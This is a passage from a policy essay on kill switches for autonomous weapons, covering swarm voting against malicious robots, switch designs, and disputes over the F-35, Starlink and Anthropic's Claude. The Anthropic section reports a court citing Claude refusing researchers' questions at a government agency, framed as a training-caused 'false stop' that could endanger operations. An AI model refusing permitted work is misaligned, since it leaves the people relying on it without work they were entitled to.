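Designers may want drones in a swarm to be able to stop one another when they can't reach headquarters. A nearby drone might detect within a second that another is attacking the wrong thing. But the drones have to vote on whether to stop it, and an enemy can try to rig the vote.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) reports a test with real robots. Five legitimate robots tried to agree on a common direction while three malicious ones each pretended to be two extra robots, giving the malicious side nine identities to five. Without protection, all the robots quickly adopted the malicious direction and crashed. An existing method that rated each robot's trustworthiness did little better, because it initially rated the malicious messages as trustworthy. The paper's method identified and excluded those messages,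 and the legitimate robots settled on a direction within the range of their original ones. The test did not involve a decision to stop, but fake members could swing a vote on stopping in the same way.

Signed identities remove the fake members. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) describes a system in which a trusted authority gives each robot an identity before deployment, and the robots sign their messages with it. Three malicious robots then have only three votes against five. An enemy who steals a real robot's key can still send misleading messages in its name, so the robots accuse one another of misbehaving and build a list of members to ignore. A captured drone could also make false accusations. Requiring several accusers makes this harder but also protects a drone that only one neighbour has seen misbehave, the same trade-off the five officers faced.

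*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) shows that such votes can remove many good robots. The swarm began with twelve robots and kept admitting new ones, each with a 50% chance of being "Byzantine", meaning unpredictably faulty or malicious. Members could vote to expel one another. When newcomers had to wait longer for voting power, the swarm expelled almost all the bad robots, even cleverly designed ones, but also many honest ones. One reason was that a rule meant to catch colluding robots flagged any estimate very close to the swarm's average, and the honest robots' estimates moved close to that average as they came to agree.

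In a swarm of weapons, each wrongful expulsion would be a false stop, and the voters often can't tell a faulty robot from a malicious one. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) points out that a robot with broken wheels looks the same as one that has stopped on purpose, and a dirty sensor produces the same wrong readings as a lie. Its system lowers a faulty robot's reputation instead of excluding it, and the robot can regain that reputation if it recovers. A weapon swarm could use a similar rule. Neighbours could suspend a drone's permission to attack for a few minutes, but any longer stop would require a signed order from headquarters. A captured drone could then disrupt its neighbours but could not ground the swarm for long, especially if each member could suspend only one other.

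### How the designs compare

The entries below describe what each design changes when an army adds it to an ordinary remote stop command.

| Design | False stops | Missed stops | Jamming | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | A stolen key stops fewer weapons | More likely in a force-wide stop, because some keys may be unavailable | Little change | Secrets from one weapon don't work on the rest |
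| Threshold control | Much rarer if the holders are independent | More likely as the number of approvals rises | Can block approvals sent by radio | One captured key holder is not enough |
| Expiring permission | More likely, through jamming or outages | Last no longer than the permission | Stops the weapon when the permission ends | Captor has limited use, unless they reset the clock |
| Limit on reach | Affect fewer weapons | More likely or longer in a mass stop | Little change | Still allows a stop for a small captured batch |
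| Reversible disarming | Less costly if the army replaces the key | More likely if an enemy can restart the weapon | Little change | Leaves the weapon intact |
| Onboard limits | Possible through false positions or limits set too tight | Do less harm, because the mission ends anyway | Time and attack limits still work | Weapon is less useful elsewhere until the captor alters it |
| Separate stop circuit | Slightly more likely | Rarer when the mission software fails | No protection | Captor may be able to remove it |
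| Signed orders over several swarm routes | Faulty members can't forge an order | Rarer, because one member can't easily block every route | Orders may get around a jammed area | Captured member can withhold orders but not create them |

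## Who would hold the switch, and would armies accept it?

Under threshold control, several people must approve a stop, but an army still has to choose them. The switch could belong to a commander in the field, the national command, the state that exported the weapon, the company that made it or supplies its software, or an international body. Any of them could stop a weapon that its user needs, or refuse to stop one that has become dangerous.

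| Holder | Misuse to fear | Refusal to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Field commander | A captured or threatened commander grounds the unit's weapons | A commander under fire ignores a ceasefire |
| National command | A thief with the key, or a faction at headquarters, grounds the whole force | A government lets an unlawful attack continue |
| Exporting state | It opposes the buyer's war, perhaps after an election | It protects a client that is abusing the weapons |
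| Manufacturer or software supplier | It objects to how the buyer uses the weapons, or its own government gives it orders | It fears losing the customer |
| International body | The owner's rivals win a vote or steal the key | One member vetoes the stop |

Soldiers already take orders from the first two holders, field commanders and headquarters. A field commander can see what a drone is doing, and would lose only a few drones if the enemy took over the switch. Headquarters can overrule a commander who won't stop firing, and can still act if that commander is dead. But headquarters is further from the fighting, so an official there who has just watched a drone hit a civilian car may ground drones that are protecting troops elsewhere.

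The other three holders are outsiders, whose aims may differ from the user's. Three disputes since 2025 are evidence of how much power suppliers have.

### The F-35

In March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The F-35 has a pilot, but its buyers have the same worry as anyone buying an autonomous drone with a switch that the supplier controls.

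Officials denied that such a switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence said his country had no indication that the Americans could ground its F-35s. The Swiss defence department said nobody could block the jets through outside interference with their electronics. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, referred reporters to those two statements (Trevithick and Rogoway, *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, 2025). The Pentagon's F-35 office then said, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*, 2025).

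These denials are less independent than they look, because the manufacturer was citing its own customers. A customer that is not allowed to open the jet's sealed electronics also cannot easily rule out a hidden switch. But nobody has produced evidence that one exists.

The better-documented concern is that the jets depend on continuing American support. Many of their electronic components are sealed, and buyers must send them to approved facilities for repair. An American-run computer network manages spare parts and loads each jet with mission data, including details of enemy air defences. A unit in the United States programs and tests that data for most foreign operators, and American policy bars those operators from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software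 updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. She said they would be difficult to keep flying for long without American parts and maintenance.

An exporter can withdraw support by no longer sending parts and data, which gradually makes the fleet less useful. This works like an expiring permission, but without a fixed end date. It could restrain a buyer in a long war, but it can't recall a jet that has already taken off. An enemy can't trigger the cutoff with a radio transmitter, although Trevithick and Rogoway warn that hackers might use the support network to feed the jets bad information or disrupt their operations.

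The United States has already used its control of the programme against one ally. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for.

Canada and Portugal said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their options. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 jets and had a contract for the first 16, which it did not cancel. It was also in a trade war with the United States, so fear of a kill switch was at most part of the reason. Giving up the aircraft would be hard for countries that already rely on it. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it.

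### Starlink in Ukraine

In February 2026 SpaceX showed that a supplier can cut off one army in a war while continuing to serve its opponent. The company had never officially sold Starlink terminals in Russia, but reports since 2024 say Russian troops got them through third countries and registered them to front men. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that by the end of 2025 the terminals were on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

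SpaceX couldn't turn off the service near the front without also cutting off Ukrainian forces, as The Washington Times (2026) explains. Ukraine instead drew up a "whitelist" of approved terminals so that the company could disconnect the rest. Businesses could apply from 3 February, and by 5 February Ukraine said that Russian troops had lost access.

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. A source in the Ukrainian General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A Russian channel quoted by The Insider said that forward assault groups had lost all contact with the outside world. The channel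 had less reason than Ukrainian officials to exaggerate the damage, so the disruption was probably real, but none of these sources measured it.

The whitelist also caused false stops. Fedorov said some Ukrainian troops had problems because they hadn't promptly submitted their private terminals for approval. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, told soldiers who owned terminals to register them in an army app, but said this function would become available later. An army that gives renewals only to weapons on an approved list would have the same problem whenever a unit received new drones that a clerk hadn't yet added.

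SpaceX stopped a communications service rather than the weapons themselves. A drone that needed Starlink to reach its operator would lose its link, but one that chose its own targets could continue. Russia could also fall back on its mesh networks. The episode was a success for Ukraine, but it depended on a private company agreeing to help, because Ukraine had no switch of its own.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

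The third dispute was over whether a software supplier could shut down an AI model during a military operation. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

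On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. In a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael alleged that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. He told a court on 17 March that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

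Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied that the company had a back door or remote kill switch and said its staff could not log in to a military system to alter the model, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He added that Anthropic could not see what military users typed and could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved it.

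The government did not rebut this evidence. In his next statement to the court, a week after his first, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude down and discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that they feared Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. In its ruling of 27 August, the California court treated it as undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. It observed that many software suppliers could try to hide something harmful in an update. The court relied on Anthropic's uncontested account, which is weaker evidence than an independent inspection of the software.

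The finding also applies only to the way the Pentagon ran the model. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the military version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could cut off a customer at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, said its agreement with the Pentagon allowed "cloud-only" use, with its models running in data centres and not inside weapons. A weapon that needed such a model would stop working properly if someone cut the connection, according to Transformer. Anthropic objected that the division between data centre and weapon isn't so clear. A drone might use a distant model to plan an attack and a small program on board to recognise the target, so cutting the connection could leave it flying with the plan it already had.

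A cloud company can also hold the switch. The Pentagon said it was working with cloud providers to ensure that Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude by themselves. That limits Anthropic's control, but the military still has to trust whoever runs the computers.

A second court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, under a different law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. They found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s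 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Such a refusal would be a false stop that occurs without anyone sending a command, because its cause would have been in the model since training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals the court cited.

The vote was two to one, and the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but the appeals court found that the order it reviewed had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

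Neither court found that Anthropic had a kill switch, but the dispute shows how strongly an army may object to even a contractual limit. Palmer Luckey of Anduril argues that if companies can overrule elected leaders on such matters, executives will control American foreign policy, as reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). His company advertises a kill switch in every weapon, which is consistent with this view if only the customer can use it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it in operations.

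Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government could buy something else, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a good answer when the buyer knows about a restriction before signing and has time to find another supplier, but it would be a poor one for a remote switch that could take effect in the middle of a battle. Michael alleged that Anthropic had wanted something in between. He said its leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two red lines. Anthropic later offered to state in the contract that it had no right to veto lawful military decisions.

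A foreign buyer who trusts a manufacturer with a switch would also be trusting that manufacturer's government, which can give the company orders. Before the February deadline, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without restrictions. In Scientific American, Zittrain described the general problem that companies increasingly control their customers' devices remotely and governments can command the companies.

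### Would users remove it?

A soldier who has a drone can try to disable its switch. If the switch works by a stop command, the soldier only has to keep the drone from receiving it. An expiring permission is harder to defeat, because the soldier has to alter or replace the part that checks for renewals.

Soldiers may want to remove the switch even if it saves lives overall, because a false stop endangers the troops who rely on the drone, while a missed stop often endangers civilians or the other side. Suppose a switch saves ten villagers for every soldier who dies because of it. A government might reasonably keep it, but the soldiers would have a strong reason to take it out, and their commander might pretend not to notice.

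An owner can use seals, inspections and punishment to discourage tampering. A supplier can also refuse to repair a weapon that somebody has opened, but this threat matters much less to someone who builds drones from consumer parts than to an F-35 operator. A switch is therefore easiest to protect in complex weapons whose exporter can already restrain the buyer by withholding support, and hardest in small, cheap drones, which armies can own in the greatest numbers. SpaceX avoided this problem with Starlink because it could disconnect terminals from its own network, where users had nothing to tamper with.

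Governments can also negotiate more control over the weapons they buy. Israel is the only F-35 operator to have negotiated the right to fly its jets outside the American support network, install its own software and carry out its own major maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Zittrain cited American arms sales to Israel as deals that already had agreed limits, which a kill switch could enforce more strongly. Israel's F-35 deal suggests that the buyers with the most influence would be the first to refuse a kill switch. Buyers with less influence might accept it or try to build the weapon themselves, as Turkey is doing with its own stealth fighter.

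If buyers did accept switches, exporters might sell more weapons, as Zittrain feared. Suppose a country exports 1,000 missiles without switches and thieves steal 10% of them, or 100 usable missiles. Reassured by switches, the country then exports 3,000 missiles fitted with them, and thieves steal 300. If the switches disable 90% of those, only 30 remain usable. If thieves learn to bypass half of the switches, 150 remain usable, more than the original 100. In this example, switches reduce the danger only if they disable more than two-thirds of the stolen missiles.

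### A switch for the whole world

A worldwide switch would require states to let an outside body stop their weapons during a war, possibly after a vote that included their enemies. A state might agree if it feared other countries' drones more than it valued its own. But stopping both sides' autonomous weapons at once would favour the side that relied on them less. If one army has 100,000 soldiers and few drones, and its opponent has 20,000 soldiers and needs drones to hold the line, the stop favours the larger army. It also favours an invader who has just taken a province and wants to keep it.

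The UN Security Council could in principle decide when to use the switch. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution, so each could protect its own weapons and those of its allies. Every other state would be accepting a switch that in practice could not be used against the most powerful countries.

The veto would prevent the switch from being used in most wars between states that have a protector on the Council. The Council could still use it against a group that none of its members support, as Zittrain suggests. But such a group would have stolen most of its weapons, and the original owner could stop those with its own switch. The Council's switch would help only if the owner had collapsed, had lost its keys, or was itself the offender and had no protector.

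If the Council instead had to approve each renewal of an expiring permission, a single veto could disarm every state that had joined.

Even if states agreed on the rules, inspectors would have to check that every weapon had a switch, that the switch worked, and that nobody had since disconnected it. Random tests could help with the first two. Suppose 5% of a country's declared drones have no working switch. If inspectors send a test stop to 59 of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that fails is

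**1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.**

This holds for a large force of almost any size, so inspectors wouldn't need to test every drone. But they can test only the drones a country has declared, and a warehouse of undeclared drones is much easier to hide than a squadron of bombers. A government could also program its weapons to obey stop orders only during inspections. To rule that out, inspectors would have to examine the software, and a government would worry that they might go home knowing its flaws.

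Checking that the switch is still connected is harder. An army could replace a drone's circuit board after it passes inspection, and inspectors are unlikely to be at the front when war starts. Expiring permissions would let inspectors catch some cheating by withholding a renewal and seeing whether the drone still flew, but only with drones they can find.

States could enforce a ceasefire without sharing a key. Each government would stop its own weapons at the agreed time, and observers would watch for drones that were still attacking. The observers could not shut those drones down, so they would hold no key for an enemy to steal. Governments that could not agree on binding rules in Geneva would concede much less this way than by sharing a key.

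### Mutinies and coups

A switch also changes who has power within a country. If a brigade with 200 autonomous drones rejected the government's orders and advanced on the capital, a headquarters that could stop the drones remotely might end the mutiny without sending other soldiers to fight the brigade. The government would have the same protection against a commander who used autonomous weapons to start a war without permission.

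People who seized headquarters in a coup could use the same switch against units that would resist them, because the weapons would respond to anyone with the codes. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers whose cooperation is needed, and a central switch would let a few people disarm many of those who remain.

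Giving each unit's drones a separate key could make this danger worse. An order that stopped every drone in the country would also stop the plotters' own, but with separate keys they could ground the loyal units' drones and keep theirs flying. The army could prevent this by dividing the keys among services with different commanders, so that no faction could disarm all the others. But a service that mutinied would then hold the keys to its own drones, and the government could not shut them down.

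A country could require people outside the armed forces, such as a senior judge and a parliamentary opposition leader, to approve any stop order. Coup plotters would then need their cooperation to send one. But if the same people also had to approve renewals of the weapons' operating permissions, the plotters could disarm loyal units by arresting these people and waiting for the permissions to run out.

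Which danger is greater depends on whether a country has more to fear from rebellious units or from its leaders. A ruler who distrusts the army has the strongest reason to want a central switch, which that ruler's opponents have the most reason to fear.
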